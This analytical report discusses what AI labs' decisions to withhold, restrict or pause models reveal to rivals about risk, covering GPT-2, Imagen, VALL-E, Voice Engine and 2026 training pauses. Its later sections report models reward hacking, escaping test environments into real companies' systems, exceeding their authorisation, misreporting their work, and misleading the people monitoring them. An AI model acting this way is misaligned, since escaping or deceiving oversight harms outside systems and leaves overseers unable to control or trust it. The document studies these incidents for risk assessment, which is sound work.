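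In this model, a lab's speed carries information about danger, but a slower lab does not always think the danger is higher. Gan varies how much labs learn from each month of safety research, which also changes the risk of developing at the original speed. When that risk falls from 75% to 51%, labs speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 78%. When it rises to 86% because they learn less from safety research, they raise their share to 95%, the maximum allowed, because delay adds too little safety to justify falling behind. A lab racing at full speed might therefore think the danger is small, or think it is large but that waiting would hardly help.

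Competition also affects speed. If arriving first matters half as much, the research share falls from 50% to 8%, even if the technology is just as dangerous. A developer that saw a rival slow down this much could easily conclude that the rival had become more worried about the risks, when only its commercial incentive had weakened.

Gan's results also support the worried lab's reply. If one of the three labs cuts its research almost to zero, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A lab could sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still decide that it would lose too much by slowing down alone. The other two labs slow because the first lab's restraint changes their chances of winning, so a developer should not count the three slowdowns as independent judgments that the work is dangerous.

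The two models differ mainly in these assumptions:

| | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two states, identical in the basic version | Several identical labs |
| Choice | When to deploy | A constant share of computing power for research |
| Effect of one player's restraint | The rival deploys instead, with the same risk in the basic version | That player's part of the hazard falls |
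| Reward for being first | Nearly everything | Better odds of a prize, with some value left for the others |
| Safety work | Improves with time at a fixed rate | A fixed 5% of computing power |

Current AI companies don't fit either description well. Albergotti's view that the market is not winner-take-all counts against the preemption paper's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower's share rises to half, the paper's threshold for deploying early becomes infinite. Gan allows for a less decisive race but leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during it, which could change how fast they choose to move.

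In the basic versions of both models, the players all know the same facts about the danger, so neither model directly describes the developer's problem. No player has run a private test and found something the others missed, so there is nothing to learn from a rival's restraint. To use either model, a developer must imagine rivals with different beliefs and ask which of them would have held back.

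## Withheld voice, image and text generators: concern about narrow misuse

Sometimes a company withholds a system because it sincerely believes releasing it would do harm. A rival can still misread this restraint if the rival is trying to estimate a different harm.

Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta each built systems that produced convincing text, images or speech, but withheld some or all of that work from the public. Their main concern was narrow misuse, meaning people using a system for a specific harmful purpose, such as copying a customer's voice to get into a bank account. They did not say they feared losing control of the systems.

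A lab judging the danger of voice fraud has to consider how convincing the copied voices are, how many criminals want to use them, and whether banks still accept a voice as proof of identity. It can get this right without having thought much about the danger of losing control, which depends on what a system might do on its own initiative and whether anyone could stop it. The safeguards also differ, since asking speakers for their consent protects them from impersonation but does nothing about a system that ignores its instructions.

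The danger of narrow misuse also depends less on how capable a system is in general. A small program that can only copy voices may be more useful to a fraudster than a brilliant chatbot that speaks in a few preset ones. (Some misuse could do far wider damage, as with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.)

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

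*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over the next nine months. The model came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). OpenAI released the smallest in February, then progressively larger ones in May, August and November. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse. Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI time to study each version before deciding whether to release the next.

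The experiments partly supported these fears. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times story, picked out the most readable results and showed them to people. Readers found the second-smallest model's articles credible about 66% of the time. Articles from the two largest models scored about 75%, statistically similar to real Times articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced text fairly consistent with each ideology.

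But when OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, it found people talking about misusing the model but no direct misuse. The talk had declined by the middle of May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was less immediate than OpenAI had thought. They added that public forums reveal little about sophisticated criminals or governments, and that an easy-to-use tool could later let unskilled people misuse the model.

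So OpenAI's original refusal was a judgment made under uncertainty, which the company partly revised after collecting evidence. A rival that treated the February refusal as a finding that GPT-2 was dangerous would have given it too much weight. But the full release in November didn't show that OpenAI thought the model was harmless. By then, OpenAI had published enough about GPT-2 for determined people to rebuild it, and some already had. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it was possible. A student at the Technical University of Munich had also rebuilt GPT-2 and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. His restraint didn't keep a copy from the public because the Brown students were willing to publish theirs, as in the unilateralist's curse.

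### What OpenAI could not learn about other labs

Like the developer in the earlier examples, OpenAI did not know before announcing GPT-2 whether other labs would develop and publish similar systems, or how soon. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of publishing a model often depends on what other labs decide to publish. Withholding GPT-2 for nine months might prevent a good deal of harm if nobody else could build anything like it for two years, but very little if another lab released a similar model in March.

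OpenAI was also "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts" afterwards, since labs usually keep their results private until they publish a paper. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that labs experiment with better ways of communicating with one another.

Some organisations publicly followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their text generator, Grover, in stages. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided not to release some of its internal ones. The company AI21 noted that the model behind its new demonstration was no larger than the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

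A developer might therefore have counted several refusals in the autumn of 2019, but they deserved less weight than the same number of independent judgments. These organisations had watched OpenAI's decision, and some had discussed the risks with OpenAI. Their caution may have come partly from the same arguments and partly from a new idea of how a responsible lab behaves.

### Imagen

In May 2022 Google described Imagen, a system that generates realistic pictures from text. In the company's tests, people strongly preferred its pictures to those of several other systems, including DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had already opened to some users. Google published the method but did not release the code or a public demo.

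*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced Imagen, gives several reasons for withholding the model. People could use such a system for harassment and misinformation. Part of Imagen's training data came from LAION-400M, a set of web images and captions in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's small-scale checks, Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

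Imagen also drew people less convincingly than other subjects. Raters judged its pictures more realistic than real photographs 39% of the time, and 44% of the time once Google had removed the images of people. This was a weakness in the product as well as an ethical concern. Google said later that year that it was worried about its reputation, and a company with that worry would also have been reluctant to release a system that drew biased and unconvincing people.

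The paper lists the problems, so it tells outsiders more than an unexplained refusal to release the model would. It shows that Google was concerned about how people might use the pictures and about what the model had learned from its training data. Another developer planning an image generator could check its own data for the same faults, but the list would not help it estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system.

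### VALL-E and Voicebox

In January 2023, Microsoft introduced VALL-E, a model that can imitate a speaker's voice from a recording a few seconds long, and it introduced a better version in June 2024. Both models convert the recording into a sequence of numerical codes, then use it to predict the codes for a new sentence in the same voice. Another program turns the predicted codes into sound.

*VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that the newer system was the first of its kind to reach "human parity". Microsoft asked 20 native speakers of American English to compare its output with real recordings of 40 people, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The original VALL-E scored −0.27 and VALL-E 2 scored +0.03, so listeners found the newer system's speech about as natural as the recordings.

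Microsoft's researchers warned that people could use VALL-E 2 to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker. They recommended that any real-world version confirm the speaker's approval and include a tool to detect artificial speech. They measured how natural the copied voices sounded, but not how much fraud the system would cause or how many people would benefit from it. Another lab can therefore infer from Microsoft's decision to withhold the system that its researchers took impersonation seriously, but the lab gains no new test results about fraud.

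Withholding the model could not stop others from using the technique for long. Microsoft trained it on public audiobook recordings with 16 Nvidia V100 chips, a type already about seven years old. Many universities and small companies could afford the same setup, and the paper explained the method in detail.

Meta announced a similar system, Voicebox, in June 2023. It could imitate a voice from a short sample, remove noise from a recording and replace misspoken words. Meta published a paper but kept the model and code private, citing the risk of misuse.

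### Voice Engine

OpenAI came closer than Microsoft to selling a tool that anyone could use to copy a voice. It developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and explained in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) that the system needed only a 15-second recording to imitate someone. OpenAI had been testing it with a small group of partners, including doctors who used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour.

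OpenAI decided "to preview but not widely release" its voice-cloning technology because of the danger of impersonation, which it considered especially serious in an election year. Partners testing it had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the audio to make it traceable and urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identity.

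BGR, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI had planned to offer the feature to 100 developers on 7 March under the name Custom Voices. The company had already set prices and trademarked the product, but it postponed the launch and announced the product later that month without letting anyone sign up.

OpenAI kept using the underlying model, however. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that Voice Engine had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since November 2023. Both used a few preset voices recorded by professional actors. OpenAI was withholding the ability to copy any voice a customer supplied, while earning money from a safer use of the same model. A rival that heard only that OpenAI was withholding Voice Engine would have overestimated how much OpenAI had given up.

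### What is available now

By the autumn of 2026, companies had released some of these systems or their successors, and similar tools were easy to find.

| System | Status in 2026 | Comparable tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fully public since November 2019 | Much stronger free models, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss |
| Imagen | Original model never released, but Google later sold newer versions | Stable Diffusion, free to download since August 2022 |
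| VALL-E 2 | Still a research project | Microsoft's "personal voice", which requires a recording of the speaker's consent |
| Voicebox | No known public release | Chatterbox, a free voice cloner that Resemble AI published in 2025 |
| Voice Engine | Apparently replaced, with copying of real voices still restricted | Voice cloning from ElevenLabs and xAI |

In July 2026, Microsoft still described VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, with no plans to put it into a product or open it to the public. Yet its cloud business sells a service that creates a synthetic version of someone's voice, provided the speaker records a statement that names the customer's company and agrees to this use. Microsoft's continued refusal to release VALL-E 2 therefore does not mean it thinks nobody should sell voice cloning.

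Digital Trends compared VALL-E 2 with Voicebox and with products from Google and ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in artificial speech. Elon Musk's xAI also offers to copy a voice from a clip of up to two minutes.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. The Decoder reported after a later release of audio models that developers still could not copy voices, and that Voice Engine seemed to have been replaced by the audio abilities of GPT-4o, a general model. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices, but only for customers OpenAI considered eligible. When OpenAI brought its newer voice model to developers in September 2026, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* advertised custom voices as a selling point.

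Even then, OpenAI kept the restriction on real people's voices. By late October, it let any developer create a voice from a written description such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". To copy a voice from a recording, a customer still needed OpenAI's approval and a second recording of the same speaker reading a consent statement.

This pattern fits a sincere concern about impersonation better than a purely commercial motive. The previous section's test was whether a company quickly follows once competitors have released something similar. Competitors sold voice cloning for years while OpenAI restricted it. OpenAI widened access in December 2025, but the only custom voices it later opened to every developer did not belong to any real person. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits from people whose voices its customers had copied, but those lawsuits would have been about impersonation too.

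### Matching the refusal to the question

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 70% chance that the harm from fraud using its new voice model would outweigh the model's benefits, and less than a 1% chance that it would lose control of its next general model. It withholds the voice model and starts training the general one, which is far more capable. Both decisions follow from what it believes. But newspapers report the first as a company holding back AI over safety fears, and the second attracts little attention.

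Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example is deciding whether to train a similar general model and is mainly worried about loss of control. It has counted four refusals, which at s = 0.5 left a 54% chance that the step is good. One of them was this lab's decision about its voice model, but that refusal was about fraud, so it should not count against the general model. The lab has already taken the step that the developer is considering, so the developer should count the lab as a release, like the rival that turned out to sell its system in the United States. This raises the chance to 91%.

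In this example, a developer that misread one sincere decision would have nearly given up a project that the evidence supported. In other cases the same error could make it too confident. If a rival says its voice model is safe because its detector catches nearly all artificial speech, the developer has learned nothing about whether the rival's general model might act against instructions.

Events in the spring of 2024 were close to this example. In March, OpenAI announced that it would not widely release Voice Engine, which it described as a small model. The concern was voice fraud. In May, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could do far more, and addressed the same concern by limiting the model to preset voices.

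A lab's decision to withhold a voice cloner over concerns about fraud may still be slight evidence about its other fears. Suppose labs that fear loss of control are a little more careful about everything and would withhold a voice cloner 60% of the time, compared with 50% for other labs. A developer who thought there was a 20% chance that a rival had this fear should raise that estimate to 23% after learning that the rival had withheld its voice cloner.

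The link might be stronger for GPT-2. OpenAI presented the staged release partly as practice, and Solaiman and colleagues expected partnerships like theirs to become more important as AI systems became more powerful. A lab has more reason to practice if it expects to build something very dangerous later. But it could expect this and still think the danger manageable, or many years away. The lack of any mention of loss of control in 2019 also doesn't show that OpenAI was unconcerned about it, since even a very worried lab would hardly have expected GPT-2 to escape.

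The refusals are much more informative to a developer planning its own voice cloner. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had all built such systems and cited the risk of misuse. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be, because anyone can see how a fraudster might use a copied voice. A developer deciding in 2026 would also have to consider how much harm one more voice cloner could add.

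### What a withheld product reveals about the lab

These cases show that some labs review their systems before release and will sometimes withhold a product because of what they find. That history can affect how much a developer learns from the same lab's later decisions.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a rival has no working review and releases everything it builds. If the rival does have a working review, it follows its tests as in the worked example, so it releases 84% of good systems and 16% of harmful ones. Seeing the rival release a general model multiplies the developer's odds that the model is safe by only 1.6, because the rival might have released it without checking. But if the developer has already seen the rival withhold a voice model for safety reasons, it knows that the rival has a review, and the general model's release multiplies those odds by 5.3.

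A lab's caution about voice fraud can therefore make its later releases more reassuring. It doesn't make its later refusals more worrying, because in this example a lab with no review would never refuse to release anything.

The calculation assumes that the same review also covers loss of control, which it may not. A team that knows how to measure stereotypes in pictures, as Google did for Imagen, will not necessarily notice that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is not being monitored. Before relying heavily on a rival's release as evidence of safety, a developer should look for signs that the rival tested for the danger in question.

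The cases also differ in how much potential revenue each company gave up. Imagen and VALL-E 2 were research projects, and OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019 for GPT-2 to improve. Voice Engine is better evidence that a company was willing to forgo revenue, since OpenAI had already set prices for the feature it postponed.

Critics of the GPT-2 decision said OpenAI withheld the model to get publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses the accusation that the company was trying to generate hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of news coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Few people outside the field would have heard of GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it.

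Others debated the decision on its merits. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argues for releasing the model, without claiming to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defends OpenAI, arguing that AI research can continue sustainably only if labs consider how people might misuse what they release.

OpenAI's own researchers, Solaiman and colleagues, believed that media attention had prompted the interest of the people discussing misuse on forums. A lab that cared only about preventing misuse might have kept quiet about GPT-2 altogether, but then it could not have warned anyone that such models were coming.

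After the headlines faded, OpenAI did several things that a company seeking only publicity would have had little reason to do. It negotiated agreements with four research institutions, built a detector that recognised the largest model's writing about 95% of the time, and spent months reading forums. It then reported that unskilled abusers were less of a threat than it had feared, which made its original warning look less impressive. OpenAI may well have both enjoyed the attention and been sincerely worried.

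A developer that wants to know whether OpenAI has a working review process should care whether publicity or a sincere fear of fake news was the stronger motive, because a publicity stunt would be poor evidence of such a process. It doesn't need to resolve the dispute if it only wants to learn about loss of control, since neither motive would be much evidence about that danger.

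## Restraint in public release compared with restraint in training and internal use

A developer and its rival may be deciding about different steps even when they fear the same danger. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff relied heavily on a model stronger than its best product, and that it did not plan to release this model. Another developer might learn something from this restraint when deciding whether to sell a similar model, but when deciding whether to train one, it should consider that Anthropic had already done so.

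### What can go wrong at each step

A company also tests its system between training and internal use, and this testing can be dangerous. Customers can misuse a system only after its release, but loss of control can begin much earlier, once a company lets a partly trained model run code or use other tools.

| Step | Main dangers | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to cheat or deceive, or acts outside its training environment | Almost nothing until the company announces it |
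| Internal testing | A model without its usual safeguards attacks real systems | The damage, if a victim notices it |
| Internal use | The model sabotages research or tampers with the company's systems | Company risk reports and leaks |
| Limited release | A chosen user, or someone who steals that user's access, misuses the system | The announcement, and sometimes the partners' names |
| General release | Any customer misuses the system | The product itself |

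Developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for completing them. A model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own RL environments (practice tasks and their settings) where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on that summer's security incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

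Anthropic chose only faulty environments for this experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes this wrong. But it suggests that training alone can create the danger, before anyone uses the model.

Testing can be riskier than everyday use, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that existed only inside the company, so keeping that model off the market had not protected outsiders from it.

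Anthropic then found that Claude models had also broken into real computer systems during tests. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Until then, Anthropic's decisions could not have reflected these incidents, so a rival could not have learned about them from its actions.

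When staff use a model for daily work, it may gain access to the company's code, research and computers. Anthropic has considered how a model with this access could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) goes through eight routes to disaster that Anthropic examined in August, including weakening safety research, hiding flaws in code to help later models, and corrupting their training data.

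OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes why the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and during limited internal use OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It could discover these failures only because it had already begun to use the model, and it used what it learned to build better tests.

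Anthropic has also admitted that its pre-release checks did not detect the degree of misalignment that the testing incidents revealed. A rival's continued use of a model is therefore only modest evidence that the model is safe.

A company's own rules can help outsiders work out whether it is worried about training a model or releasing it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI could therefore refuse to release a High model and still consider it acceptable to train. A Critical rating is more relevant to the decision to train. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting these rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

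### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic's August risk report describes two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 was somewhat more capable. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks it carried out largely by itself, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The risk report said Anthropic had no current plans to release Model 2 externally.

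Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. If this is true, Model 2's absence from the market is very weak evidence of danger. If a lab would leave nine out of ten such versions unreleased for ordinary research reasons, then s is 0.9 for any one of them, and learning that it was withheld can barely raise the estimated odds of harm.

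The test results partly support Anthropic's explanation. On a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 may have been a specialised research tool that would have made a less impressive product. As thezvi points out, Anthropic may also have thought it too dangerous to release, or worried that it would speed up other developers.

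In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, though a rival might connect it with the decision to withhold Model 2. The higher rating did not stop Anthropic from releasing strong models. Anthropic kept the rating a few weeks later when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, whose overall cyber capabilities it described as the strongest of any models it had released.

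Anthropic also acknowledged that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. It still used the model internally, which is evidence that it thought internal use acceptable, but not that it had measured the danger well.

### Why labs might keep research models to themselves

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. One question was whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed it, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected public release. The others gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

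The most common argument for expecting internal use was commercial. In 12 interviews, researchers suggested that releasing such a model would help competitors catch up. In 10, they mentioned limited computing power, since chips serving customers can't run a lab's experiments at the same time. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Researchers raised security or the spread of dangerous capabilities in only six interviews, and this category included the fear that rivals would copy a model by training their own on its answers.

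Other researchers doubted that labs could keep their best models to themselves. In ten interviews, participants mentioned financial pressure to release, and in seven they suggested that governments might step in to stop companies keeping such models private. One startup founder argued that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and do so partly by showing investors growing revenue. But a lab can earn revenue without selling its best model, and another participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and use it to produce cheaper models for customers.

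The study records what researchers expected and doesn't show what companies later did. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 interviews, and found ten of the participants through personal contacts or recommendations. They also used an AI system to help classify the answers. Despite these limitations, most of the reasons for internal use would apply equally to a safe model. A developer should therefore assume a high s when a rival withholds a model that is especially good at AI research.

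OpenAI also had a stronger model than the one it was preparing to sell. On 8 September 2026, a week after announcing that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly, it revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios described this model as more powerful than Astra. A developer that looked only at OpenAI's products would have underestimated what OpenAI had been willing to build.

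### The two Astra models

OpenAI made separate decisions about different parts of GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026 it paused some work on the model because of the model's hacking abilities, but said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It still planned a broad release, but would at first give the strongest cyber functions only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

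A developer planning to release a general model with similar restrictions should count OpenAI as having gone ahead, while one planning to give every customer unrestricted hacking tools should count it as having held back. For a developer still deciding whether to train such a model, the security measures OpenAI added during development are more useful evidence than the restriction on customers, which is almost irrelevant.

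On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's own behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", and that it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also describes a trade-off between laziness, where an assistant gives up at the first obstacle, and persistence, which may lead it to do things nobody has authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

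This refusal is more relevant to loss of control than OpenAI's decision to withhold its voice-cloning tool, because a model that exceeds its instructions for customers may do the same for OpenAI's own staff. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Few people would want to pay for an assistant that is asked to tidy a folder, deletes files elsewhere on the computer, and then gives a misleading account of what it did, even if they had no fear of a catastrophe.

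Jain's explanation also gives a rough idea of how far the model fell short, which a refusal alone would not. "Didn't quite" suggests a narrow failure, although a company has an obvious reason to describe its problems as small. Associated Press (2026) described the decision as a delay and reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. OpenAI resumed that training three days after announcing that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

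### The dispute over unreleased models

By late November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning training as well as release. Mills's Axios report of 24 November described unreleased models at both companies that were far more capable than their public ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* said that some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, they would "be able to trick us successfully".

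Yeni Şafak reports that people at the two companies were debating whether to halt training and whether to keep future models for internal use only. Business Today adds that the companies were considering a compromise in which customers would use the models through business, scientific and mathematical applications, without getting the models' full capabilities.

Restricting customer access and stopping training address different dangers. Restricting access makes sense if the main fear is misuse, but it does much less about a model that deceives the people monitoring it, because those people work inside the company. An employee who wants training to stop probably fears something that keeping the model inside the company would not solve.

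The report's anonymous warnings are good evidence that some well-informed employees thought training too dangerous, but they are not the companies' own risk judgments, and they are weaker evidence that the executives who could stop training agreed. Both companies had continued to use unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician, for instance, reportedly used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize problems.

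### Pauses in training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It gradually resumed this work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in RL training for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring.

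OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold when OpenAI published this account, while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Many Astra training and evaluation jobs were also on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. But other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). A rival that heard only that OpenAI had paused training might have overestimated how much work had stopped.

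The next day, Axios contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position. Anthropic had said the previous Friday that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But by then it had probably paused some training. On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed at the end of July. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

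Most of Anthropic's RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better automatic detector of escape attempts. Anthropic had also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests, but had resumed both. A rival comparing the companies' public statements in mid-August would have counted one lab pausing training when there were probably two.

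Anthropic's post of 31 August also described earlier restraint that had been almost invisible from outside. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its main RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those environments. The freeze did not halt all training.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. A rival that noticed fewer new features might have guessed that Anthropic's engineers were struggling.

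OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then sent teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its research systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them some form of internet access.

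OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* also reports that both resumed. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses and decided to train these models without internet access until it had better safeguards.

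OpenAI resumed training its models at the start of October but did not announce this until 23 October. It had earlier said that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so for those three weeks a rival could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI still lacked that confidence.

OpenAI's confidence did not prove that its systems were secure. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

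### Which step a developer should compare with its own

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to train a general model and is worried about losing control of it. It thinks there is an even chance that a certain rival, which has the means to build and sell such a model, is seriously worried about the same thing. It expects worried and unworried rivals to behave as follows:

| What the rival does | If worried | If unworried |
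|---|---|---|
| Stops before internal use | 60% | 5% |
| Uses the model internally but doesn't sell it | 20% | 35% |
| Uses the model internally and sells it | 20% | 60% |

If the developer learns only that the rival isn't selling such a model, the chance that the rival is worried rises from 50% to 67%. If it then learns that the rival uses the model heavily inside the company, the chance falls to 36%, below the original 50%. The lack of a product was evidence of worry mainly because the rival might have stopped at an earlier step.

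These percentages are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If an unworried company sold nearly everything it built and kept a model internal only 5% of the time, keeping one internal would be a sign of worry. That might be true of an ordinary consumer product, but it is less likely for a model that is good at AI research, since the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest several reasons why an unworried company would keep such a model to itself.

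A developer should therefore first look for rivals that faced its own decision. The 2026 cases give different answers depending on what the developer is deciding:

| Case | Evidence for a developer deciding whether to train | Evidence for a developer deciding whether to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Anthropic went ahead | Anthropic held back, perhaps for ordinary research reasons |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI went ahead after adding security | OpenAI went ahead, but restricted cyber functions |
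| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI went ahead | OpenAI held back because of the model's behaviour |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI held back, then resumed without internet access | Little direct evidence |

A rival's refusal to sell a system is weak evidence about whether to train one, especially if the rival trained the system and still uses it. But the rival's decision to train isn't strong evidence that training is safe, because the rival may have missed a problem, as Anthropic's auditors did, or may have thought, like a lab in Gan's model, that it would lose too much by stopping alone.

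The conditions under which a rival resumes training also matter. OpenAI's decision in October suggests that it considered training its best models too risky with internet access but acceptable without it. A developer planning to train a similar model with internet access should therefore count OpenAI as having held back, while one that has already cut its training systems off from the internet should count OpenAI as having gone ahead.

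The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were only partly independent warnings. OpenAI's disclosure in July had prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and both companies were responding to models that had reached real systems during tests. A third developer should therefore give the two pauses less weight than two pauses prompted by unrelated problems. But both companies paused because of evidence of danger, rather than a chip shortage or a court order, so the developer should check whether its own models could also reach real systems during tests.

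A developer should also avoid counting one refusal twice. If a rival decides not to train a model, it will have nothing to use internally or sell later, so the missing product adds no new evidence of danger. If the rival trains the model, uses it for six months and then declines to sell it, that is a separate decision, and the rival may have learned something new in those months.

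## When holding back is a credible sign of concern

Restraint is good evidence of concern only if a company loses more by holding back than an unconcerned company would accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 and lost time and money by doing so. A rival can't treat those losses as proof that the companies were worried, because a company also gains something from looking careful and may hold back for that reason alone.

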